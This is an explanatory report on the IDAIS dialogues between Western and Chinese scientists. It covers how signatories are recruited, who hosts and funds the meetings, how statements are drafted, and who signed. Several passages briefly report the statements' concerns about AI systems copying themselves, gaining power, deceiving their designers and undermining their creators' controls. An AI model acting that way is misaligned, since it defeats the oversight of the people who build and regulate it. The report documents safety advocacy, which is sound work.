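# How Western and Chinese Signatories Are Recruited for International Scientist Statements on AI Safety

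## Joint AI safety statements and the meetings that produce them

A joint statement on AI safety is a short text about the risks of AI that individuals from several countries sign in their own names. Since October 2023, small groups of Western and Chinese scientists have produced five such statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of invitation-only meetings that moves between Europe and China. The signatories warn that AI systems could escape human control or help people carry out attacks on a very large scale, and they ask governments and AI companies to take specific measures against these risks.

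*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) uses the term "joint statements" more loosely, as a heading that covers both the IDAIS texts and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments including those of the US and China adopted at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Governments that adopt a declaration commit themselves, at least politically, whereas scientists who sign an IDAIS statement do so in a personal capacity and don't commit the universities or companies that employ them.

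### The five dialogues

Four scientists started the series, two from Western universities and two from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and chairs the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Andrew Yao, also a Turing laureate, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

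Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk developed the first International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting with FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. SAIF has run the series since, first as a project of FAR.AI and now as an independent non-profit. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings up to June 2026.

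| Place | Date | Organisers | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Compulsory registration of powerful models; red lines that trigger shutdown; a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | SAIF, Beijing Academy of AI | Five specific red lines for AI systems |
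| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states; proof of safety before deployment; research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety assurance from developers; red lines that outsiders can verify; research on systems that are safe by design |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | That states recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to prevention |

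Accounts of the meetings disagree on a few details. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* dates the first meeting to 31 October 2023, the day the organisers released the statement. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October, which fits the organisers' press release, where they wrote that the scientists had met "earlier this month". The meeting took place at Ditchley Park. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* in the magazine Noema, wrote Bletchley Park, perhaps confusing it with the venue of the governments' AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. FAR.AI gives 6 September as the start of the Venice meeting, while IDAIS gives 5 September.

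The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, and require the developers of the most advanced systems to accept outside audits (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). They also wanted red lines that no AI system may cross, with immediate shutdown of any system that did, but they did not say what the lines should be. They said leading developers should spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund safety research in at least the same proportion.

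IDAIS set out the red lines five months later in Beijing, in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line, on deception, is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four.

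In Venice the participants turned to enforcement. They proposed requiring developers to present a "safety case" for any model that exceeds a set threshold. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) defines this as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. National AI safety authorities would agree on incident reporting and contingency plans, and researchers would develop ways for states to check developers' claims and eventually one another's. In IDAIS's version of the statement, the participants call for research funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the version that Gardels printed sets a target of one third.

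The Shanghai requests mostly repeat earlier ones. What changed was the tense. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. (Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, was one of the signatories.)

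The London statement was a bigger departure from earlier ones. The signatories put human attackers first and warned that within a year even people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They called for testing before release, with thresholds set in a "legal compact" and not just voluntary promises, and for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility. Loss of control over AI, the main concern of the Shanghai statement, appears near the end as one of several future risks.

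The statements are published in English and Chinese, so signatories in effect vouch for two texts, which do not always match. The London signatories wrote in English that trillions of dollars and millions of lives were at stake. The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The discrepancy is probably a mistake rather than a disagreement.

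### Conveners, attendees and signatories

A convener is a person or organisation that decides to hold a meeting and chooses whom to invite. A host partner is a local institution that helps to organise it, as the Beijing Academy of AI did in 2024. A convener can also belong to a partner institution. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a host partner in 2025, and Russell's centre at Berkeley was a partner of the Oxford meeting.

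Most people involved are both attendees and signatories, but a name on the statement does not establish that someone attended, nor does attendance establish that they signed. IDAIS lists Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai, yet Zhou is not a listed signatory, although two research scientists from the laboratory are. Zhang Ya-Qin helped to convene the Venice meeting and appeared in the conveners' photograph there, but he is not on the list of signatories that IDAIS publishes. Neither IDAIS nor FAR.AI gives a reason in its account of the Venice meeting.

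Geoffrey Hinton, who holds both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, was not on the Oxford list and first signed the statement from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (FAR.AI, 2024) names him among the attendees, but Concordia AI wrote in the summer of 2025 that his trip to Shanghai that July appeared to be his first visit to China. If so, he either joined the Beijing meeting remotely or only signed the statement.

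### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US and Chinese officials held such talks about AI safety in September 2026 and agreed to continue them. Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and officials who attend unofficially. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included serving military officers. Track II talks include only private experts. Neither Track 1.5 nor Track II carries official weight, according to staff of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), but their privacy lets participants build trust and try out ideas that their governments cannot or will not raise.

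IDAIS is usually considered a Track II dialogue, and *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) classifies it as one. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), by Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draws on their seven years in another Track II dialogue, which covers AI and national security and involves more policy experts than scientists.

The meetings do not quite fit the Track II label, which strictly means that no government takes part. The Venice signatories include Ong Chen Hui, assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. Officials have also joined parts of the programme. In Beijing, the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, after they had settled the text. Still, nobody on the lists for the first four meetings is listed with a title from a US or Chinese ministry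 or department, and the distinction matters most between those two countries.

The lists do include government-linked participants: people who advise a government, used to serve in one, or work at a body that a government funds or directs, but who do not represent one. Among the Oxford signatories, Sana Khareghani had led the British government's Office for AI, and HongJiang Zhang chaired the Beijing Academy of AI. Yao comes close to fitting this category. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names him among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A Chinese official said in 2025 that CnAISDA's founders had set it up "with the support of the government".

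In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American ones, because the Chinese state has more political influence over universities and companies. Their example was the Beijing Academy of AI, which develops advanced models, receives money from both the central and city governments, and arguably has no American equivalent. They warned that these connections could limit what Chinese participants say and change how others hear them, but did not want organisers to exclude them for that reason. Heide is the SAIF co-founder, and the guide came out on the same day as the Oxford statement. About four months later, the Beijing Academy of AI was SAIF's host partner.

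### What the names add

The IDAIS statements give readers much less to check than an ordinary research report, where readers can examine the data and methods and the authors' identity is secondary. The London statement provides no dataset or model to support its forecast about cyberattacks within a year, and its only footnote defines "non-state actors". The Shanghai statement is a partial exception because its signatories described several cases of AI systems that had behaved deceptively.

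The signatories also cannot order anybody to do what they recommend. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines, but his signature placed no obligation on the company. By contrast, the 22 Chinese companies behind a separate set of voluntary safety commitments signed as companies. Because a statement presents little evidence and carries no authority, its influence depends largely on how much weight readers give to the people who signed it.

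Those who publicise the statements seem to recognise the value of well-known signatories. Tsinghua AIR's headline for the London statement names Bengio, Yao and Zhang before mentioning the subject, the prevention of widespread harm from AI-driven attacks. IDAIS announced the Shanghai meeting with "Hinton, Yao, and Global AI Scientists". Readers use the names too. In a July 2026 memo, MIRI, an American research institute, cited warnings by Yao and other Chinese scientists alongside remarks by President Xi Jinping to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI. The same warnings would hardly have belonged in the memo if they had come from unknown researchers.

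Gardels goes further, arguing that money and security fears have left AI development to "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only the ethical weight of disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside could correct this. He believes the Pugwash meetings of Western and Soviet scientists did the same for nuclear arms. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice dialogue, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Some of the people who signed there were not disinterested either. Tang Jie was chief scientist of Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman was on the technical staff of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

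If a statement depends this much on who signs it, the choice of signatories matters at least as much as the wording. Anyone who agrees with an open letter can be asked to sign it, but the conveners of a private meeting choose most of the possible signatories before anyone drafts the statement. So it matters who is invited, who invites them and on what grounds, and whether a different list would have affected the governments being addressed differently.

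## From invitation to signature: organisers, hosts and drafting

The organisers of IDAIS publish the names of signatories and some attendees of each meeting, but not the invitations. Researchers therefore have to use announcements, signatory lists and grant records to infer how someone came to sign. These sources cover the drafting and signing fairly well, but contain much less about how signatories were first approached.

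### Conveners, secretariat and brokers

Well-known scientists are the public face of the series, and a small staff runs it. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI presented the four founding scientists as the conveners of the first meeting and said it had "organized and facilitated" the event. The same four convened the Venice meeting. In London they stood in the front row of the group photograph, and Tsinghua IIIS named them as founding members in its caption.

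A senior researcher is presumably more likely to respond to Bengio or Yao than to a young non-profit. The signatory lists are consistent with the conveners inviting people they know. Xu Wei, who signed in Shanghai, is vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Yao heads, and He Tianxing, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is an assistant professor there. Dawn Song, who signed the first three statements, teaches at Berkeley, as Russell does. But few senior people work on AI safety in any country, so the conveners would probably know most of the plausible guests anyway.

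SAIF's staff know the Chinese side well. Fynn Heide, the executive director, studied Chinese data and technology policy at two consultancies and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, according to FAR.AI's profile *Fynn Heide*, and later worked on Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertises places with SAIF on its page *Safe AI Forum*, which lists two more researchers: Isabella Duan, who works on US–China coordination, and Saad Siddiqui, who studies what the leading AI powers might agree on. SAIF wanted applicants to know the "key players" in Chinese AI governance, knowledge that anyone drawing up a guest list would also need.

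These organisers are also signatories, so they have a stake in the text as well as in the arrangements. Heide signed at all four meetings from Oxford to Shanghai, and Duan and Siddiqui signed in Venice and Shanghai. Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, has signed every statement up to Shanghai. He also joined SAIF's board when it became independent, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

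In one contact on record before a meeting, Heide led a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI in March 2026, about a month before the London meeting, and held a seminar with Yao, its dean, and other researchers. Tsinghua IIIS described the visit as an academic exchange on AI safety and did not mention invitations. Yao had helped to start the series, so he hardly needed recruiting. The visit could have let the secretariat discuss the next topic with him as a convener and meet colleagues he might bring, but there is no evidence that either happened.

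Other organisations bring Chinese and foreign researchers together without running IDAIS. Of these, Concordia AI, whose founder Brian Tse signed in Shanghai, seems the most likely broker. It hosted a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 5 July 2024 (Concordia AI, 2024). At least seven speakers had already signed an IDAIS statement, including Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Robert Trager of Oxford. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, spoke there two months before signing in Venice.

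Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, presented the academy's AI safety benchmark at the 2024 forum and then joined a panel that Tse moderated. A year later, both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. This sequence is about as complete as the public record allows, but it does not establish that Concordia AI put Wei forward. Other prominent speakers, such as Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory, are on none of the IDAIS lists up to Shanghai, and people who work on the same narrow subject tend to meet at conferences.

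SAIF has disclosed little about this stage. Neither the IDAIS website nor Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* explains who has the final say over the guest list, how many people decline, or whether a convener or host can veto a name. Heide's 2023 guide to running such meetings, written with Guest and Aird, includes advice on choosing participants. But it covers international dialogues in general and predates four of the five IDAIS meetings, so it cannot explain why SAIF later invited one person and not another.

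### What host partners add

Each host partner has put at least one of its own people on the list, except the Ditchley Foundation, which provided the house for the first meeting. The table shows the hosts of the first four meetings and the signatories IDAIS lists under each host's name.

| Meeting | Host partner | Signatories from the host | Signed an earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell | First meeting |
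| Oxford, 2023 | FAR.AI | Adam Gleave | First meeting |
| Beijing, 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | HongJiang Zhang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | HongJiang Zhang |
| Venice, 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Dawn Nakagawa | None |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao, Xu Wei, He Tianxing | Yao, He |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie | Lu |

The Beijing Academy of AI's founding chairman, current chairman and director all signed. Nakagawa, the Berggruen Institute's president, signed only in Venice. Nobody from either organisation was on the list by the Shanghai meeting, as one would expect if hosting had helped their people get onto the earlier lists.

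However, the last column shows that every later host except the Berggruen Institute had an earlier signatory. HongJiang Zhang signed in Oxford five months before the Beijing Academy of AI became a host, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice ten months before the laboratory did. Trager had signed three statements before the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which he directs, co-hosted the London meeting. So signatories may bring in hosts at least as often as hosts bring in new signatories.

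The listed affiliations may not be the ones people held when they signed, because IDAIS updates job titles. It lists Gillian Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University under all four statements, although FAR.AI called her a University of Toronto professor when it announced the Beijing meeting in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Lu or He could likewise have joined their present institutions after Venice.

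A host may also recruit signatories from outside its own staff. Two scholars from Fudan University in Shanghai, Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong, signed for the first time when the meeting was held in their city. Their listed posts suggest that neither works for a host partner, and IDAIS does not explain how they came to take part.

### Who pays

SAIF and IDAIS depend on philanthropy. The largest recorded sum is $1,167,513, which the foundation Good Ventures gave SAIF in two grants recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $580,000 for SAIF and $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These grants total about $2.7 million, though some of the money pays for SAIF's research and other work.

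The committee behind Tallinn's $500,000 grant approaches organisations itself and does not take applications, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. Tallinn discusses possible grants there with two advisers and a small group of anonymous voters. So at least one large donor actively wanted these dialogues to continue.

Host partners presumably pay some of the costs. The Venice meeting took place in the Berggruen Institute's building, the Casa dei Tre Oci. The Beijing meeting was at a hotel, the Aman Summer Palace, and the London meeting was at the Royal Society. SAIF has not published what a meeting costs, how it divides the cost with its hosts or whose travel it pays for.

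Funding affects recruitment because guests put their names to the resulting statement. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an IDAIS page with profiles of the participants, advertises that SAIF takes no funding from corporate AI labs. The statements ask governments to audit and license developers, or to delay their products, and critics on either side could easily attack an academic who signed one at a meeting funded by a developer. Government money would raise a different problem, since a Chinese professor could hardly attend a meeting funded by Washington without seeming to take part in American diplomacy, and an American would face the same problem at a meeting funded by Beijing. Private donors avoid both difficulties. This explanation is inferred from the participants' position, and SAIF has not described its policy in these terms. The policy does not exclude company employees, several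 of whom have signed.

Philanthropy also has a drawback, because the donors already hold a view. Good Ventures files its grants to SAIF under potential risks from advanced AI. Tallinn has also given money to institutions whose leaders sign the statements, including $4 million in 2024 to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and $280,000 to the Cambridge programme that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Shanghai signatory, directs. In 2025 Tallinn gave $311,000 to Trager's initiative at Oxford, which co-hosted the London meeting a year later. This doesn't mean that a donor chose any of the guests, but someone who doubts that extreme risks deserve this much attention could see donors, organisers and signatories as one circle, and might decline an invitation for that reason.

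### Drafting

The participants draft the statements quickly. In Beijing, they presented research agendas and ideas for regulation on the first day and had agreed on the red lines by the end of it. In Venice, they began with sessions on early warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and based the statement on those discussions. In London, they drafted and signed their statement within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS.

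The London text has twelve sets of recommendations, some of them quite technical, such as filtering dangerous biology out of training data and translating old software into programming languages that prevent common memory errors. A group that size could hardly have written it from scratch in three days, so somebody probably brought a draft. SAIF's researchers are plausible authors, since Duan's recent work covers technical safeguards against misuse. Tsinghua IIIS credits the text to the scientists and governance experts as a group, and IDAIS credits the earlier texts the same way.

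The text is not always published as soon as the meeting ends. A Financial Times report, which Today in the Markets reprinted, dates the Beijing statement to "the days after the meeting", although FAR.AI wrote that the participants had agreed on it by the end of the first day. A delay gives the organisers time to polish the text and collect signatures from people who did not travel. It may also explain why Gardels printed a firm funding target for the Venice statement while IDAIS's version has a vaguer one. Either somebody softened the target after the participants had agreed on it, or Gardels worked from an earlier draft.

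In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the scientists settled the text before presenting it to outsiders. In China, these were senior officials and company executives. In Venice, they were policymakers and other experts, including former heads of state, who joined for the latter part of the programme, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Settling the text first protects the scientists' claim to have written the statement themselves and spares officials from negotiating over it.

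It also means that some signatories had little part in the drafting. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and United Nations human rights commissioner, signed the Venice statement but joined the meeting on the second day, after the scientists had prepared the text. She may have asked for changes, but IDAIS describes the policymakers as discussing how to put the proposals into effect, so her signature is probably better read as an endorsement of other people's work.

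### How wording affects who can sign

IDAIS prints names under its statements without reservations or dissenting notes, so each person has to accept the whole text or stay off the list. The drafters can keep more signatories by leaving room for disagreement. The Venice statement, as Gardels printed it, says experts agree that AI will probably match and surpass human intelligence "in the coming decades", and that many of them expect this imminently. It calls on states to prepare whatever the timescale, so someone who expects such systems in 2027 can sign alongside someone who expects them in 2050.

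The choice of verbs probably also made it easier for people from Zhipu AI and Anthropic to sign. States "should" make developers test their models regularly, but they "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case for the most capable ones before further training or release. The measure that would burden developers the most is therefore optional.

The red lines from Beijing are broad in a different way, because they apply to all AI systems and name no company or country. An executive can endorse a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval without conceding anything about the company's current products. The premise is harder to accept. The signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and a computer scientist who favours strict regulation but regards talk of extinction as speculation would have trouble signing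 that.

Most of the London statement is about what terrorists, criminals and lone individuals could do with AI. A specialist in network security or infectious disease can judge most of it without a view on whether machines will ever escape human control. The focus on these attackers also makes the statement easier to sign across borders, because Washington and Beijing both already regard terrorists as enemies. The two governments accuse each other of hacking, so a statement about state cyberattacks would have forced signatories to take a position on their own governments.

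The English and Chinese versions of the statement define non-state actors differently. The footnote in the English text that Tsinghua AIR published defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation, whose motives may be ideological or economic. A private company that hacks on a government's orders could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. The difference may be no more than loose translation, but it affects the one term that keeps governments out of the accusation.

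The London recommendations ask for particular policies, whereas the five red lines describe outcomes that hardly anyone wants. The policies include identity checks for users of the most capable models and legal thresholds that can delay a release. The signatories considered delay especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and a developer cannot recall. An employee of a company that releases open-weight models would, by signing, endorse limits on the employer's business. The organisers' accounts of the meetings do not name anyone who refused to sign, so it is impossible to tell how many people any of this wording attracted or deterred.

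### Attending and signing

Some signatories take part remotely. Bengio joined the Shanghai meeting this way and signed its statement, as Gu Yu (古雨, 2025) reported in *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. For the Venice statement, Hinton "joined the signatories remotely", according to a New York Times photo caption in the copy of the article on Portside. IDAIS did not name him in its account of that meeting, and neither did Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), which reproduces much of the same text, but FAR.AI counted him among the "attendees".

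FAR.AI evidently calls remote participants "attendees". It used the same word for Hinton at the Beijing meeting, so he may have joined that one remotely too.

Zhang Ya-Qin's absence from the Venice list is probably a clerical error. IDAIS tags him as a Venice signatory on its profile page, and Futurism counted him as one at the time. Dawn Song has the same tag and is also missing from the list. Conor McGurk, SAIF's co-founder, has tags for Oxford and Beijing but is on neither list. IDAIS also describes Karine Perset as both an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, but the MIT post looks like a copying mistake.

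People who join only for the meetings with officials and executives are a separate group. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, met the scientists on the second day in Beijing, and FAR.AI described him as one of the executives to whom they presented the red lines. He is not on the list of signatories, but this does not indicate that he objected to the red lines.

That leaves Zhou Bowen, who attended in Shanghai but is not a listed signatory. The tags on the profile page don't show whether he signed, because only Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has one for Shanghai. Gu did not name Zhou among those who attended and signed, but named only four people. Zhou may have chosen not to sign, or IDAIS may have left his name off by mistake, as it seems to have done with Zhang Ya-Qin's.

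## The selection criteria and what the signature lists show

SAIF has not published rules for choosing its guests. The nearest substitute is a guide that Fynn Heide wrote in 2023 with Oliver Guest and Michael Aird for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The guide describes a dialogue, much like IDAIS, about catastrophic risks from AI systems that don't do what their makers intend. Participants would come from at least US and Chinese institutions, most would have a technical background, and none would officially represent a government.

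The guide came out eleven days after the Oxford meeting ended, too late to shape the first invitations. But Heide had helped develop the meeting, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI named Heide as press contact for the statement, so the advice probably resembles what the organisers were already trying to do.

Guest and colleagues admitted that they had limited experience of such dialogues. They drew on handbooks about Track II diplomacy, their own knowledge of AI governance, and three earlier sets of meetings. These were the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear arms, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a series of East-West workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019.

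### Seven traits of a good participant

The guide's main advice on invitations is to choose people who will engage constructively. It lists seven traits. Participants should:

- see the problem realistically, including how hard it may be to solve technically and politically;
- tend to follow the meeting's rules and norms;
- have good connections to the groups that the organisers hope to influence;
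- be ready to look past official positions and come up with new ideas;
- want to solve the problems under discussion;
- have good interpersonal skills;
- have a reputation as thoughtful, honest and trustworthy.

All seven traits come, with slight changes, from two handbooks, Jones (2015) and Burgess and Burgess (2010). Experienced practitioners wrote both, mainly about resolving violent conflicts, particularly those between groups within a country. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that an AI safety meeting is different, and say only that they "suspect" many of the traits would carry over.

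Some criteria carry over easily. A willingness to follow rules is arguably more useful at an AI meeting than at a peace workshop, because a careless participant could explain how to build a more powerful system. The guide recommends setting rules against sharing technical specifics, and inviting people who are likely to follow them. Good connections matter in both settings, since nobody at a Track II meeting can decide anything. Guest and colleagues expected much of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards.

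Readiness to look past official positions is less obviously relevant here. In a peace process, each side has grievances and a position that it expects its members to defend. A computer scientist from Berkeley and one from Tsinghua are not parties to a dispute in that sense, and in 2023 neither government had much of a settled position on AI systems escaping control. The trait would matter more if the scientists were discussing export controls on chips, which the IDAIS statements don't cover.

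One of Jones's examples applies to scientists better than the list of traits does. Jones suggests that a working group of Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock in a larger Indian–Pakistani meeting because they have all served on submarines. Machine-learning researchers from rival countries have a similar advantage because they read the same papers and work on the same problems.

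There was also no reason for the handbooks to cover whether a guest can judge a technical claim. The seven traits do not include technical knowledge, prizes or seniority. The guide mentions technical knowledge earlier, in its description of the meeting, and seniority only in a footnote, as one reason some participants have more influence over their employers than others.

IDAIS, by contrast, advertises on its front page that it brings together "senior scientists from around the world", and elsewhere calls them "leading scientists". This is compatible with the guide's description, because a famous professor may well have good connections and a reputation for honesty. However, the guide treats these as separate things to look for, and someone can win a Turing Award and lack the patience for three days of drafting. The guide's list therefore doesn't explain why the organisers invite laureates.

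### Advice on the mix of guests

The guide also argues that even organisers who care mainly about the United States and China should consider inviting people from other countries. Their presence makes the meeting look less like a contest between two powers, and important outsiders sometimes regard a forum of a few great powers as illegitimate. However, a wider range of people finds it harder to agree. Adding experts from third countries can also easily tilt a meeting against China, because, among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, only India is neither the United States, China nor a clear American ally. Organisers could correct this by inviting people from neutral countries or China's allies, but some of those guests might know less about the subject.

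Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with a range of views about the other side. A group of only doves or only hawks would lose influence with anyone who thinks differently. The guide doesn't explain how to find out what a potential invitee thinks. This seems hard to do tactfully, especially with a Chinese professor whose public remarks about the United States may be guarded.

The paper takes no firm position on turnover, the share of participants who change from one meeting to the next. High turnover lets more people meet and brings in new expertise when the subject changes, while low turnover builds stronger relationships and keeps people who already know how the meeting works. The paper says the right balance will probably vary.

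Organisers could also favour fluent English speakers, but they would lose some good candidates, and the Chinese side would include more people with experience abroad, who may not have the best connections at home. The alternatives, which cost more, are to use interpreters who know machine learning or to prepare a glossary of terms whose English and Chinese versions differ slightly in meaning.

The advice on secrecy is the most tentative. Keeping the attendance list from the public could protect guests from political attacks at home and stop one controversial person from discrediting the rest. But it would deprive guests of credit for taking part, and a statement without names would attract less attention. The authors did not think it possible or desirable to hide the names from governments. They suggested publishing only the names of people who would benefit, and saying openly that others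 had attended.

### Counting the signatories

The signatory lists offer a partial test of this advice. The names below come from a mirror of the IDAIS website made before the London meeting. The 19 Oxford names match the list the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in 2023.

The table puts each signatory in one category, according to the first post that IDAIS lists. "Academic" covers universities and scientific institutes, including the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where the signatories are also Tsinghua professors. "Government-linked" is used narrowly, for people known chiefly as former officials and people whose main post is at a government agency, an intergovernmental body or a non-university research institute that a government funds or directs. Fu Ying has no listed post but is in this group because she is a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

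"Organiser's staff" means people from SAIF or FAR.AI, which ran the Oxford meeting. Heide counts as staff for Oxford, although Heide's listed employer at the time was the Centre for the Governance of AI. "Country" means where a signatory works, not their nationality, so Gillian Hadfield counts under Canada for the first two meetings and under the United States after that.

| | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
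|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All signatories** | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| Academic | 13 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Government-linked | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Policy or non-profit | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Organiser's staff | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| No post listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Works in mainland China** | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Works in the United States | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Works in another country | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
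| Country not listed | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Signed an earlier statement** | – | 11 | 16 | 21 |

London is missing because Tsinghua AIR published the statement in both languages without the names of its signatories.

The IDAIS profile page, which tags people by meeting, gives slightly higher totals than the signature lists: 20 for Oxford, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. The differences come from Conor McGurk, Zhang Ya-Qin and Dawn Song, the three people whose tags conflict with the lists. If Zhang did sign in Venice, the number of China-based signatories there rises from 11 to 12.

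Across the four meetings, 58 people provided 106 signatures. Academics provided 50 of them, people from companies nine, and the organisers' own staff 13. The organisers are therefore a noticeable part of the lists, which matters when someone cites a list's length as evidence of support.

The table also shows that the "senior scientists" range from Turing laureates to assistant professors. Two laureates signed in Oxford and three at each later meeting, never more than an eighth of the signatories. At least one assistant professor signed at every meeting: Dylan Hadfield-Menell in Oxford and Beijing, Yang Yaodong in Beijing and Venice, and He Tianxing in Venice and Shanghai.

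Xin Chen, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, signed three of the four statements. The Oxford list starts with the four conveners, followed by twelve people in alphabetical order. Chen appears out of order at the end, beside Gleave and Heide. This suggests Chen helped organise the meeting, although neither IDAIS nor the Center for Human-Compatible AI mentions such a role.

### The Shanghai list, name by name

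The Shanghai list of July 2025 is the longest, and its breakdown depends heavily on how signatories are categorized. The 15 academics are Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Russell, Xue Lan, Hadfield, Trager, Max Tegmark, Xu Wei, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Gao Qiqi, He Tianxing, Pan Xudong and Chen. The five government-linked signatories are Fu Ying; Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

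The company group consists of Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Zhu Yibo of the Chinese developer StepFun and Tian Tian of the Chinese company RealAI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Brian Tse of Concordia AI are in the policy or non-profit group. Gleave, Heide, Siddiqui and Duan are on the organiser's staff. IDAIS lists no post for Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme or Maria Eitel.

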